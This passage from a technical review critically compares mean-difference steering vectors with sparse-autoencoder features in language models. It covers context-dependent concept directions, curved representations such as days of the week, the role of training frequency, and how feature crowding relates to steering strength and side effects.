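The experiment would then have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.22. The overall gap between the two methods in AxBench was only 0.07, and detecting a difference that small between kinds of concept would take around 500 concepts of each kind. So 200 would be enough only if the kind of concept makes a large difference.

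The four views predict different results. If the kind of concept determines which method wins, $D$ should rise with breadth among both common and rare concepts. If steering depends on whether a direction can influence the output, $D$ should depend on how strongly each direction affects later layers, and breadth should add little once that effect is known. If estimation errors are the main problem, better-matched contrast sets should improve the mean-difference vectors and shift $D$ in their favour. If poor selection and tuning explain the gap, $D$ should shrink towards zero as the number of trial runs grows, for example from 6 to 60.

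## Whether a concept keeps one direction across contexts

A broad concept might be hard to steer because it consists of many features. Alternatively, its breadth might not matter, and it might be hard to steer because its direction changes with the context. For example, joking about a tax return may move a model's activations in a different direction from joking about a wedding. A mean-difference vector would then average several directions, however many examples went into it.

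In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Their 20 concepts range from sycophancy and hedging to an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept, GPT-5 wrote five pairs of opposed instructions and 100 questions. Each model answered every question under both instructions of every pair, which gives 500 activation differences per concept at each layer. This design lets researchers check whether variation among these differences comes from the instructions or the questions.

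### Agreement within a question and across questions

Robertson and colleagues scale every difference to length 1 and define alignment, $A$, as the average cosine similarity over all pairs of differences at a layer. They measure it at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Let $\gamma$ be the average cosine between differences that share a question, and $\lambda$ the average between differences from separate questions. Only about 0.8% of the pairs share a question, so

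$$A \approx 0.008\,\gamma + 0.992\,\lambda$$

Granularity is the agreement within a question divided by the overall alignment, averaged over the layers:

$$G = \frac{\gamma}{A}$$

Suppose the five instruction pairs agree equally well for a steady concept and a shifting one, with $\gamma = 0.6$ for both. The steady concept has the same agreement across questions, $\lambda = 0.6$, so its alignment is 0.6 and its granularity is 1. The shifting concept has $\lambda = 0.2$, so its alignment is about 0.2 and its granularity is about 3. Averaging all 500 differences gives a vector whose mean cosine with the individual differences is 0.77 for the steady concept and 0.45 for the shifting one. The shifting concept has no single direction that suits most of the questions.

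Real concepts differ much less than this. Robertson and colleagues report granularities between 0.73 and 1.30. With $\gamma = 0.6$, a granularity of 1.2 corresponds to an alignment of 0.5 and lowers the cosine only from 0.77 to 0.71.

Granularity is also an imperfect measure of how far a direction shifts. It is a ratio, so a concept whose differences agree poorly everywhere can score 1, just like one whose differences agree well everywhere. Half of the concepts on Gemma 3 27B score below 1, which means that their differences agree less within a question than overall. This can happen because two differences from the same question always come from different instruction pairs, while a fifth of the comparisons across questions involve the same instruction pair. A low granularity can therefore mean that the five instruction pairs disagree, not that the concept is especially stable.

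### What granularity predicts

Robertson and colleagues built each steering vector from activations averaged over the model's responses, then searched for the best layer and strength. A judge model rated the steered answers from 0 to 100 for the concept and for coherence, and the final score is the average of the two ratings. A perfectly coherent answer with no trace of the concept therefore scores 50. The best score for "evil" on Gemma 2 2B was 55.3, so steering barely worked.

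Concepts with higher granularity had lower best scores (Spearman rank correlation −0.46) and needed more tuning trials to reach 95% of their best score (0.37). The abstract instead gives Pearson (linear) correlations of −0.46 and 0.44, respectively.

The −0.46 correlation pools 60 combinations of model and concept, according to an appendix, although the main text presents it as a result for Gemma 3 27B. It doesn't seem to arise just because some models have higher granularities and lower scores than others, since the figures for individual concepts also give rank correlations of −0.38 within Gemma 3 27B, −0.45 within Llama and −0.51 within Gemma 2 2B. The relationship is probably real, but it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings.

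Some of the low scores have a different cause. When Robertson and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to be apathetic or self-deprecating, the judge rated the answers' coherence at 46 and 48 on average. Every other concept except sycophancy averaged more than 70. The judge apparently rates apathetic answers as incoherent, so even a perfect steering vector would score badly on these concepts.

### Broad concepts don't have higher granularity

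According to Robertson and colleagues, concepts with high granularity tend to be narrow and hard to steer, while abstract concepts tend to have low granularity and steer more easily. Their figures for individual concepts support this only weakly. Ten of the 20 concepts are dispositions or manners, such as moralizing, hedging and humour. The other ten are subjects or kinds of content that the model keeps bringing up, such as cooking, the sea, Google or numbers. The table shows the averages for each group.

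| Model | Granularity, dispositions | Granularity, subjects | Best score, dispositions | Best score, subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.89 | 1.03 | 85.9 | 88.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.06 | 1.11 | 77.8 | 78.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.01 | 1.06 | 74.7 | 74.5 |

The narrower concepts have slightly higher granularity on all three models, but they steer about as well as the dispositions. Individual concepts differ far more than the group averages do. Cryptography is narrow, but it has one of the lowest granularities on every model and always scores above 80. Evil is a very general disposition, but it has high granularity on Llama and Gemma 2 2B and is the hardest concept to steer on both. The Golden Gate Bridge, the only landmark in the set, is near the top for granularity on those two models, with best scores of 66.1 and 61.4.

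So a concept's breadth is a poor guide to whether it keeps one direction across contexts. This counts against the view that dispositions are naturally dense directions and specific things are not, and also against the opposite view, that broad concepts are hard because they take a different form in every context.

### Is a good direction usually there to be found?

Robertson and colleagues argue that a useful single direction often exists but takes a lot of searching to find. Their best evidence comes from Gemma 3 27B. After a search, steering matched or beat the average of the five positive instructions for half of the concepts and came within two points of it for eight more. Only evil and the Golden Gate Bridge trailed by more. The comparison favours steering somewhat, because the search chose the layer and strength using the same 100 questions used for the final score. Even so, a single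 direction clearly did well for most concepts on this model.

The claim is harder to defend for the other models. The best score for evil was 59.9 on Llama, and self-deprecation reached 62.6. The search didn't find a good direction for either concept, though one may exist.

The search method matters because each trial requires the model to write 100 answers for the judge. Robertson and colleagues used an optimiser that chooses the next layer and strength from the results so far, with 50 trials per run. They then limited it to the 15 layers with the highest alignment, a measure that, like $d'$ and the signal-to-noise ratio, can be computed without steering. The average number of trials needed to reach 95% of a run's best score fell 39.8%, from 13.7 to 8.2, while the best score changed by only 0.16 points on average.

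The restriction noticeably hurt 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, with a largest loss of 10.8 points. One of the clearest failures was the Golden Gate Bridge on Gemma 2 2B. The differences agreed best in early layers at the end of the prompt, but steering worked best at layers 24 and 25. The restricted search selected layer 13 or 20 and scored 46 to 48, about the same as an unsteered model. Adding the 15 layers where the differences agreed best during the response to the search cut the failures from eight to four.

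A simpler rule, always searching the same band of layers, might save nearly as many trials on some models. On Gemma 3 27B, which has over 60 layers, 16 of the 20 best layers lie between 28 and 34. A researcher who always searched that band would rarely have missed much, but nobody could be sure of the band beforehand. Llama's best layers are more spread out, mostly between 24 and 45, and the alignment rule saved slightly more trials there (42.7%).

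Part of the difficulty also comes from how researchers average the differences. For the Golden Gate Bridge on Gemma 3 27B, a few of the 500 differences were roughly ten times as long as the rest and dominated the average. Scaling every difference to the same length raised the score by 6.5 points. This is an estimation problem, and it is not evidence for or against the bridge having a stable direction.

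### How much of the disagreement comes from the question

Robertson and colleagues also used an analysis of variance to break down the variation among the differences. On average, the question accounted for 42% of the variation, the instruction pair for 16%, and particular combinations of the two for the remaining 42%. They conclude that a single vector can't work for contexts whose directions differ this much.

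The 42% for questions is probably too high, because each question's average comes from only five differences and random variation alone makes these averages differ. If all of the variation specific to particular combinations is noise, it would add about 10 percentage points to the share for questions, still leaving a large share of roughly 30%.

The differences can disagree even if the concept's direction never changes. Suppose each difference is the sum of a fixed part for the concept and a part that depends on the question. If a model that keeps bringing up bridges is asked about cakes, its activations may also represent icing it is about to mention. If it is asked about tax, they may represent tolls. The differences would then align poorly, but averaging them would cancel the parts for icing and tolls and leave a good direction for the concept. Low agreement hurts steering only if the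 change needed to produce the concept varies between questions.

Robertson and colleagues tried three other ways of combining the differences, on eight concepts. Giving less weight to inconsistent instruction pairs changed the score by 0.1 points, and dropping the worst pair lowered it by 0.7. Steering along the main direction in which the questions differ lowered it by 18.8, which is unsurprising because that direction was almost orthogonal to the concept. They take these results as confirmation that no single vector can overcome the effect of the question, but three attempts can't establish that. The best single direction may not be an average, since on AxBench a trained direction scored more than twice as high as the mean difference on the same concepts.

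A long conversation can change a direction's apparent meaning more than changing the question does. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then replayed a conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness. By the end, the classifier labelled true answers as false and false answers as true for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?", while its results for basic science questions stayed roughly the same. Steering along a single direction could also have dramatically different effects at different points in a conversation.

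The direction for truth may have stayed the same despite the flip. The science questions stayed in place, so the direction may still represent something like "true according to the character the model is playing", and only the character's opinions about qualia may have changed. Lampinen and colleagues also suggest that the model is taking on a role. Either way, a vector built from short, isolated prompts may have a different effect twenty messages into a conversation.

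### Days of the week lie on a loop

Most of Robertson and colleagues' concepts vary in degree. The case against a single direction is stronger for concepts that have several values in a natural order, such as days of the week. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer. The seven averages form a rough loop in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday.

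If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, each step from one day to the next points about 51 degrees away from the step before it. The seven steps lead back to the start, so they add up to zero. A researcher who built a mean-difference vector for "one day later" by averaging over all seven days would therefore get the zero vector, even though each step is a valid direction at the day where it starts. A constant vector can still represent "Friday" in the same activations, because that concept has a fixed direction from the centre of the circle towards Friday.

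Wurgaft and colleagues steered from one day to another in 50 steps, each time replacing the model's activation with a point on a path between the two days' average activations. One path was a straight line, as in ordinary mean-difference steering, and the other was a smooth curve fitted through all seven days' averages. On the idealised circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is 22% of the radius from the centre, so it isn't close to any day. The midpoint from Monday to Tuesday is 90% of the radius from the centre, so that line stays close to the circle.

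The outputs largely matched this picture. The likeliest answer moved from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday along the curve, while the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the straight line. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a shorter account of the experiment from Goodfire, where most of the team works, reports that some of the predicted words weren't days. The table shows how far the outputs strayed from those the model produces without steering, added up along the path. Lower values mean more natural outputs.

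| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Both paths end at the same activation, however, so a researcher who only wants the model to answer "Thursday" can follow the straight line to its end. The curve matters for the intermediate points, or when steering has to stop partway. The measure also favours the curve, because the curve is built to pass through averages of real activations.

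### A model's estimate of a number

Researchers often need a partial push, but it can have side effects when the representation is curved. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn at random from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. Sarfati and colleagues varied the mean from 300 to 700, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, and found that the activations lay along a curve.

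They then took activations for a mean of 300 and steered them in a straight line towards a mean of 500, using the difference between the average activations for means of 700 and 300. The predictions centred on 500 but were spread far too widely. Following the curve moved the mean and kept the spread close to 100. Steering in a straight line therefore changed the model's uncertainty as well, although it was meant to change only the mean.

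Sarfati and colleagues found a similar problem with linear classifiers trained on neighbouring means. A classifier that could tell 300 from 350 became less accurate on pairs of means further along the curve. The direction of "larger" therefore depends on how large the estimate already is. The researchers acknowledge that their results cover only numbers, and that continuous scales are harder to identify in ordinary language.

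The nearest evidence about dispositions comes from *PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026), which recorded the activations of three models playing about 2,000 characters. It compared measures of the distance between characters by how often each correctly predicted which of two characters behaved more like a third. On Llama 3.1 8B, with behaviour judged by multiple-choice answers, straight-line distance was right 60.2% of the time and distance along a curved surface 65.2%. Rescaling the directions, which requires no curvature, gave 62.5%, nearly half the gain. Moving between characters along the curved surface also produced more consistent characters in between, but mostly where the surface bends sharply.

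The evidence from curves is therefore compatible with much of what Robertson and colleagues claim. Steering along a straight line can work well enough to make a model more moralizing, even if it works poorly for moving from one day of the week to another or adjusting an estimate by a precise amount.

### Leaving natural activations isn't always a failure

Wurgaft and colleagues want steering to keep the model's outputs close to those it produces naturally, but steering can succeed with activations that the model would never produce by itself. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, used function vectors to make Qwen turn verbs into the past tense and Llama translate English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama, as the change that normally occurs when the model is given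 the task. Vectors the same length as that change had very little effect.

Copying the activation at a single layer from a run in which the model was doing the task didn't work either. It gave less than 2% of the improvement that came from copying the activations at all the remaining layers. Shih and colleagues tested only two settings, chosen because steering worked well there. Still, their results show that distance from natural activations is not enough reason to reject a vector, and that researchers need to look at how it changes the text.

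### Whether sparse features would help

An SAE can provide a separate direction for each part of the curve. Replacing the mean-difference vector with a single SAE feature doesn't solve the problem of a changing direction, because the feature's decoder direction is just as fixed.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs divide curves up in roughly this way. They trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. For the days of the week, individual features responded most strongly to particular days. For years, some features responded to the decade, while others responded to the last digit and so fired every ten years. But several features often covered the same stretch of a curve, and rebuilding a curve took many more features than the curve has dimensions.

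A Friday feature would probably steer a model towards Friday about as well as a mean-difference vector for Friday, since both should point in much the same direction. But it would not work for "one day later", which requires turning down the feature for the current day and turning up the one for the next, so the researcher has to know the current day. Bhalla and colleagues argue that steering with single features is often ineffective or brittle because pushing a single feature moves the activation off the curve. That seems plausible for ordered concepts, but it is an interpretation of how the features are laid out rather than the result of a steering experiment.

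To steer with the whole group, a researcher first has to find its members. Grouping features by how close their decoder directions are worked poorly, because features for different parts of a curve needn't point in similar directions. That may be one reason Liu and colleagues' method paired a feature for medical test results with one for punctuation. Grouping features by whether they fire together, or tend not to, worked better. It recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, although Bhalla and colleagues call this approach a workaround rather than a solution.

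### Letting the direction vary

The more direct remedy is to choose the steering direction to suit the context. *IDEEA* (2026) clusters the activations on each side of the contrast set and matches the clusters across the two sides, which gives several directions for one concept. At inference, it uses either the direction closest to the current activation or the nearest cluster's direction. It could therefore use one direction for jokes about tax and another for jokes about weddings.

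*MetaSteer* (2026) trains an adapter whose steering vector can change with both the instruction and the concept. To test whether the adapter has just learned the usual mean-difference vector, the paper compares that vector with the adapter's average steering vector for each concept. A low cosine similarity shows only that these two vectors point in different directions. As the paper notes, some other fixed direction might still work.

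*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) keeps the direction fixed and learns how strongly to apply it at each token. This should help if a concept needs strong steering at some tokens and none at others, as knowledge about Marie Curie might. If the direction is wrong for the context, the method can do little except reduce the strength.

Robertson and colleagues recommend directions that vary with context for their high-granularity concepts, but they didn't try them. To test this, one could group similar questions, build a separate vector for each group, and compare these vectors with the overall average under the same search budget. If the concept's direction changes from question to question, the separate vectors should help numerical or Golden Gate answers much more than hedging. If they help all concepts equally or not at all, averaging had probably already removed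 whatever made the directions differ between questions.

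## Whether rarity and crowding predict steering

Measuring granularity and separation requires recording activations on a contrast set. Rarity and crowding are easier to measure. Word counts give a rough idea of how rare a concept is, and the SAE's weights alone show how crowded a feature is. If either predicted steering well, it might also help explain why a method works for one concept and fails for another.

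Frequency here can mean training frequency, which is how often a concept appears in the model's training text, or firing frequency, which is how often an SAE feature is active. A feature for a rare concept can't fire often, but a feature that fires constantly doesn't have to represent a common concept.

### Common facts have more linear representations

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested whether models represent common facts more linearly than rare ones. They studied 24 relations, such as a country and its largest city, in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and two OLMo models (1 and 7 billion). These models' training text is public, so the researchers could count how often the two halves of each fact appeared together. For OLMo, they searched about two trillion tokens for roughly 10,000 names.

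For each relation, they approximated the model's processing from a middle layer to the output with one linear map. Let $s$ be the activation at the subject, such as "Miles Davis", and $o$ the final activation, from which the model produces the object, "trumpet". The map is

$$o \approx W s + b$$

where $W$ is the average, over eight examples, of the matrix of derivatives of $o$ with respect to $s$. To test the map, they used an approximate inverse $W^{+}$ to work out how $s$ would have to change for the model to give another answer:

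$$s_{\text{new}} = s + W^{+}(o' - o)$$

Here $o'$ is the final activation for the other answer, such as "guitar". A relation's causality score is the share of these edits that switch the model to the new answer. Each edit is a form of steering, but the added vector depends on both the old answer and the new one.

A relation's causality score correlated at 0.82 with how often its subjects and objects appeared together. The correlation was lower for the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) and the objects alone (0.59), so how often a fact appears in training seems to matter more than how common its subject or object is. Causality was consistently above 0.9 once a relation's pairs had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo 1B. In the OLMo models, this held even early in training, as long as the pairs had already appeared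 often enough.

Stars and their constellations are an exception. The average pair appeared together only about 21 times, yet OLMo 7B named the right constellation 84% of the time with five examples in the prompt, but the causality score was 44%. A model can evidently recall a rare fact without representing it in a way that one linear map can edit. Bas and Novak found a similar gap between what a model can recall and how well it can be steered for public figures, though one of them, Marie Curie, is not a rare concept.

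Merullo and colleagues don't claim that frequency causes linear representations, because showing this would require training new models on altered text. Models also answer more accurately about common facts, and in the final OLMo models, causality and accuracy differed by only 11 percentage points on average. This makes it hard to separate frequency's effect on linearity from its effect on knowledge.

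The correlation was weaker for eight commonsense relations (0.42) than for factual relations, perhaps because counting word pairs is a poor measure of how often such knowledge comes up. A model can learn what historians do from a text that doesn't contain both "historian" and "researching history". The problem is worse for sycophancy or pessimism, which have no obvious pair of words to count, so we can infer little about dispositions from this evidence.

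### Rare concepts often lack a feature

How often a concept appears in the training data also affects whether an SAE has a feature for it. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues chose 100 to 200 concepts each from chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and checked whether their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature for each one. They gave Claude a prompt that named the concept and had Claude describe the five features that activated most strongly. A person then judged whether any of the descriptions was specifically about that concept.

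Common concepts nearly always had a feature, and very rare ones usually didn't. A concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of features in the dictionary that ever fire. The largest dictionary had 34 million features, but only about 12 million ever fired, so its threshold was a little under one mention in 12 million tokens. Even this dictionary had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list all of them.

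*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) gives one reason why rare concepts are at a disadvantage. A feature's decoder direction changes only on tokens where the feature is active, so if the feature is active with probability $\rho$, the average training update is proportional to $\rho$. For the same error in the direction, a feature that fires on one token in a million gets an average update a thousand times smaller than one that fires on one token in a thousand. The paper proposes a training method that divides out the factor of $\rho$.

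Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell which matters, a concept's frequency in Claude's training text or in the SAE's, because the two were very similar. If the SAE's text is what matters, a researcher who wants a feature for a rare concept could train a new SAE on more texts about it.

A dictionary can represent a concept with a combination of features, even if the concept has no feature of its own. For example, a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state could together represent New York City. But a researcher would have to find both features and clamp them together, and the model might well write about Buffalo instead, since it also fits both.

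### Rarity probably hurts SAEs first

Rarity could weaken both methods. Averaging can't produce a good steering direction for a rare concept if the model has no clean linear direction for it, and an SAE needs both that direction and a feature for the concept. But these two requirements seem to fail at very different concept frequencies.

For OLMo 7B, 1,000 co-occurrences in two trillion tokens is one in two billion. Under the $1/N$ rule, a dictionary of 131,072 features, like the one Tan and colleagues searched, has an even chance of containing a concept that appears about once in 130,000 tokens. Comparing these two frequencies exaggerates the difference, because the model can learn a relation from all of its pairs together. If a relation has 100 pairs, its 100,000 co-occurrences amount to one in 20 million tokens, which is still about 150 times rarer than the dictionary's threshold.

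The calculation is rough, since it compares facts with single-word concepts and applies a rule from Claude to much smaller dictionaries. But it suggests that models linearly represent many concepts that a typical SAE has no feature for. Averaging should have the advantage for these concepts, because a researcher can write a hundred texts about an obscure village church even if the church rarely appears in the training data.

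This is a problem for the idea that features are good for steering narrow concepts, since narrow concepts tend to be rare. The Golden Gate Bridge and the Eiffel Tower are among the most famous structures in the world, so they are unrepresentative of narrow concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen's good results with forum tags may also depend on popularity, as they suspect.

No one seems to have compared dense directions and sparse features on common and rare concepts. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) tested whether rarity predicts steering, but with a third method, which changes the experts that a mixture-of-experts model uses. These experts are subnetworks, and the model sends each token through a few of them. Steering worked strongly for religion and money and weakly for law, but it didn't work reliably for medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion or time.

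One hypothesis in that study was that concepts with rarer words are easier to steer. But religion steered best, even though the model already gave religious words a higher probability than the words for most of the other concepts. With only nine concepts, this rules out little more than a simple rule that rarer is easier. Steering failed for emotion there, but Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude very effectively with emotion vectors, so one kind of intervention may work well on a concept where another fails.

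### Features that fire on more than a tenth of tokens

A disposition can affect every word of an answer, so one might expect its SAE feature to fire very often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) examines features in Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than 10% of tokens. The paper calls these features dense because they fire often, a use of the word unrelated to the dense directions that come from averaging.

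Some researchers had suspected that frequently firing features were artifacts of SAE training. To check, Sun and colleagues removed their directions from the model's activations at layer 25 and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer frequently firing features. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary features didn't have this effect, so the frequently firing features apparently reflect something in the model itself.

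Many of these features come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An SAE feature can't have a negative activation, so the SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. For steering, amplifying one feature in a pair is almost the same as subtracting the other.

The table shows most of the types that Sun and colleagues identified.

| What the feature tracks | Where it is common |
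|---|---|
| Distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph | Before layer 10 |
| Distance from the start of the whole text | Throughout |
| Whether a word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Early layers |
| The current topic within a particular text | Middle layers |
| How certain the model is of the next token | Last layers |
| The first letter of the next token | Final layer |

None of these is a disposition. But the types cover less than half of the frequently firing features, so pessimism or agreeableness could be among the rest. A disposition could also be spread over many features that each fire less often.

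A direction can change the output a good deal without favouring any recognisable word. Features that track certainty typically promote meaningless tokens when passed through the final projection, yet removing one pair at layer 25 made the model noticeably more certain of its next token. Most of this effect disappeared when Sun and colleagues kept the final normalisation from rescaling the activation in response.

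Sun and colleagues tested steering on the features that track the current topic. In one text, a feature at layer 12 fired on facts about a casino, and its opposite fired on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two features fired on healthcare and on a press conference. For each pair, they had Gemma continue a text without steering and then with steering towards each feature, at twice the strength that feature had reached earlier in the text. A judge model decided whether each continuation was more like the earlier passages where one feature fired or those where the other did.

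Steering often changed the topic as intended. For one pair at layer 13, 81.5% of the changes went in the right direction. For the 11 best pairs, the judge found 2–5% of continuations unclear when it compared them with passages from the same text, and 53–80% unclear when the passages came from other texts.

So these features can steer well, but a researcher can't choose one labelled "casino" and expect it to work in another document. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the features might have a fixed but very abstract meaning that neither they nor the judge recognised. Running the same test on ordinary features, whose meaning should carry over between texts, would have shown how much of the increase in unclear judgements is unusual.

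### Crowded features needed a smaller push

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tested whether crowding predicts how hard a researcher has to push. They measured the cost of steering with a feature $f$ as the smallest strength that raises the refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points:

$$\alpha^*(f) = \min\{\alpha : B(\alpha, f) - B(0) \ge 0.10\}$$

Here $B(\alpha, f)$ is the share of 100 safety-related prompts that the model refuses at strength $\alpha$, which takes eight values between 0.25 and 20. The main measure of crowding, neighbour density, is the average cosine similarity between the feature's decoder direction and its 50 nearest neighbours.

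The table gives the rank correlation between density and the push required, among features that reached the target. A negative correlation means that more crowded features tended to need a smaller push.

| Model | Layer | Dictionary size | Features that reached the target | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 | 16,384 | 88 of 100 | −0.288 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 | 65,536 | 89 of 100 | −0.435 |
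| Gemma 2 2B | 22 | 16,384 | 73 of 100 | −0.512 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24 | 16,384 | 54 of 100 | −0.125 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 16,384 | 73 of 75 | −0.546 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36 | 16,384 | 54 of 100 | −0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 131,072 | 300 of 300 | −0.188 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 131,072 | 300 of 300 | −0.220 |
| Qwen3 8B | 18 | 32,768 | 98 of 113 | about 0 |

The relationship was moderate on most Gemma layers and weak on Llama. Using only the closest neighbour instead of 50 gave correlations of −0.266 and −0.163 on Llama's two layers. On Qwen, density had a positive correlation of 0.275 when Khan and colleagues included the features that never reached the target, so crowded features were more likely to fail there.

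Researchers also can't use density to choose a steering strength. On features held out from the fit, a regression on density and two other measures explained at most 7% of the variance in the strength required. This is partly because the strengths were so coarse. On Gemma 2 2B at layer 20, nearly all the successful features needed a strength of 2, 3 or 5. At best, researchers can use density to decide which features to try first.

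The study covers only refusal, which it measured by searching answers for phrases such as "I cannot" and "As an AI". This search caught only 57.5% of the refusals that an independent judge identified in a sample of 160 answers. Khan and colleagues argue that the true relationship is therefore stronger than the one they report. That would follow if the missed refusals had nothing to do with crowding. But if crowded features tend to produce stock phrases and isolated ones tend to produce politer refusals, the errors could have created part of the correlation.

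It's also unclear how many of the features have anything to do with refusal. All 300 Llama features raised the refusal rate by 10 points at some strength, which suggests that pushing the model in almost any direction might do so. The study didn't steer with random directions, which would have tested this. On Gemma 2 9B, 59 of the 75 features never fired on 99 prompts from the pool used to select them, which is odd because Khan and colleagues chose them partly for firing more often on such prompts.

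### Crowding and side effects

Khan and colleagues left side effects to future work. Evan Duan had measured them a few months earlier in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, for 300 features in each of four models. Duan added each feature's decoder direction, at a strength of 1, at the last token of short Wikipedia passages and recorded the change in the logits and in the SAE features of a later layer.

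One measure was stability, which is how consistently a feature changes the output across contexts. If $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in the logits in context $i$ and $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ is the average change over $n$ contexts, then

$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\!\big(\Delta\ell_i,\ \overline{\Delta\ell}\big)$$

The other was collateral, the average number of features in the later layer whose activation changes by more than 0.05.

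Duan then tried to predict the side effects without steering. The predictors included crowding, the lengths of a feature's encoder and decoder vectors, which features fire together, and the output footprint. The footprint is the length of the logit vector produced by passing the decoder direction straight through the final projection. In the table, the first two columns of numbers give the rank correlation between predicted and measured collateral for held-out features. The gain is an average over eight measures of stability, collateral and effect size.

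| Model | Firing frequency alone | Combined predictors | Average gain | Best single predictor of a side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.390 | Crowding: more collateral (0.466) |
| Pythia 70M | −0.05 | 0.61 | 0.421 | Footprint: more collateral (0.391) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.193 | Encoder length: more stability (0.350) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.451 | Footprint: more collateral (0.464) |

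Firing frequency barely predicted collateral. Duan excluded features that almost never or almost always fire, which narrows the range of frequencies and may hide some of their predictive value. Still, the combined predictors did much better on the same features.

In GPT-2, steering with a crowded feature disturbed more of the later features. In Pythia, crowding correlated with lower stability (−0.360). But crowding alone didn't predict collateral in Pythia, and it predicted it only weakly in Gemma.

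In Llama, some of the footprint's success at predicting collateral probably comes from differences in the length of the decoder directions. These lengths vary a lot in Llama's dictionary but are all the same in the other three. A longer direction has a larger footprint and also produces a stronger push at a strength of 1. Dividing collateral by the size of the change in the logits should remove much of this effect. After this adjustment, the combined predictors had a correlation of 0.47 with the measured values, which is lower than 0.63 but still well above the 0.16 for firing frequency.

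To test whether the predictions were useful, Duan picked features predicted to have good or bad side effects and steered with them on new passages. In GPT-2, the features predicted to do better were more stable (0.61 against 0.54) and caused 13% less collateral for the same change in the logits. In Llama they caused 26% less collateral but weren't reliably more stable, while in Pythia they were more stable but didn't reliably cause less collateral. In Gemma they only reduced collateral, by 4%. When Duan switched to a Llama dictionary four times as large, the same combination of predictors gave differences small enough to be chance.

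These pushes were also very small. A strength of 1 is about 0.1% of the typical activation length that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured in Gemma 2 2B, and researchers usually steer Gemma models with strengths in the hundreds. In GPT-2, the reduction in collateral was no longer statistically significant when the strength rose from 1 to 2. A prediction that holds for such small pushes may therefore fail at the strengths people normally use.

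### When neighbours help and when they do harm

Crowded features can require a smaller push and still cause more side effects. Suppose that all decoder directions have length 1, and that a small push changes the refusal rate in proportion to how far it moves the activation along certain features. If $w_g$ is how much feature $g$ contributes to refusal, a push of size $\alpha$ along $d_f$ changes the refusal rate by

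$$\alpha\Big(w_f + \sum_{g \neq f} w_g \cos(d_f, d_g)\Big)$$

Steering towards refusal also moves the activation along the directions of neighbouring features. Each neighbour that also promotes refusal adds to the effect, while those unrelated to refusal do not.

In an invented example, a crowded feature has 50 neighbours, each with a cosine of 0.2 to it, and an isolated feature has none. Every feature that promotes refusal has $w_g = 1$, and the researcher wants a total change of 3 units.

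| Feature | Push needed | Movement along each unrelated neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 3 | No neighbours |
| Crowded, 10 neighbours promote refusal | 1 | 0.2 |
| Crowded, no neighbours promote refusal | 3 | 0.6 |

The crowded feature in the middle row needs a third of the push because its neighbours share the target, but pushing it still disturbs 40 unrelated features. In the last row, crowding doesn't help, and the side effects are three times as large for each neighbour.

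Khan and colleagues found some evidence that shared targets explain their result. On Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of easy-to-steer features had an average cosine of 0.129 with a refusal direction, compared with 0.038 for the neighbours of hard-to-steer features. But Khan and colleagues computed that refusal direction by averaging the decoder directions of the features they had selected. A feature in a cluster of selected features will therefore have neighbours close to this average whether or not any of them promotes refusal. The neighbours' alignment also predicted the push less well than density did (−0.450 against −0.546), the opposite of what one would expect if alignment were the reason.

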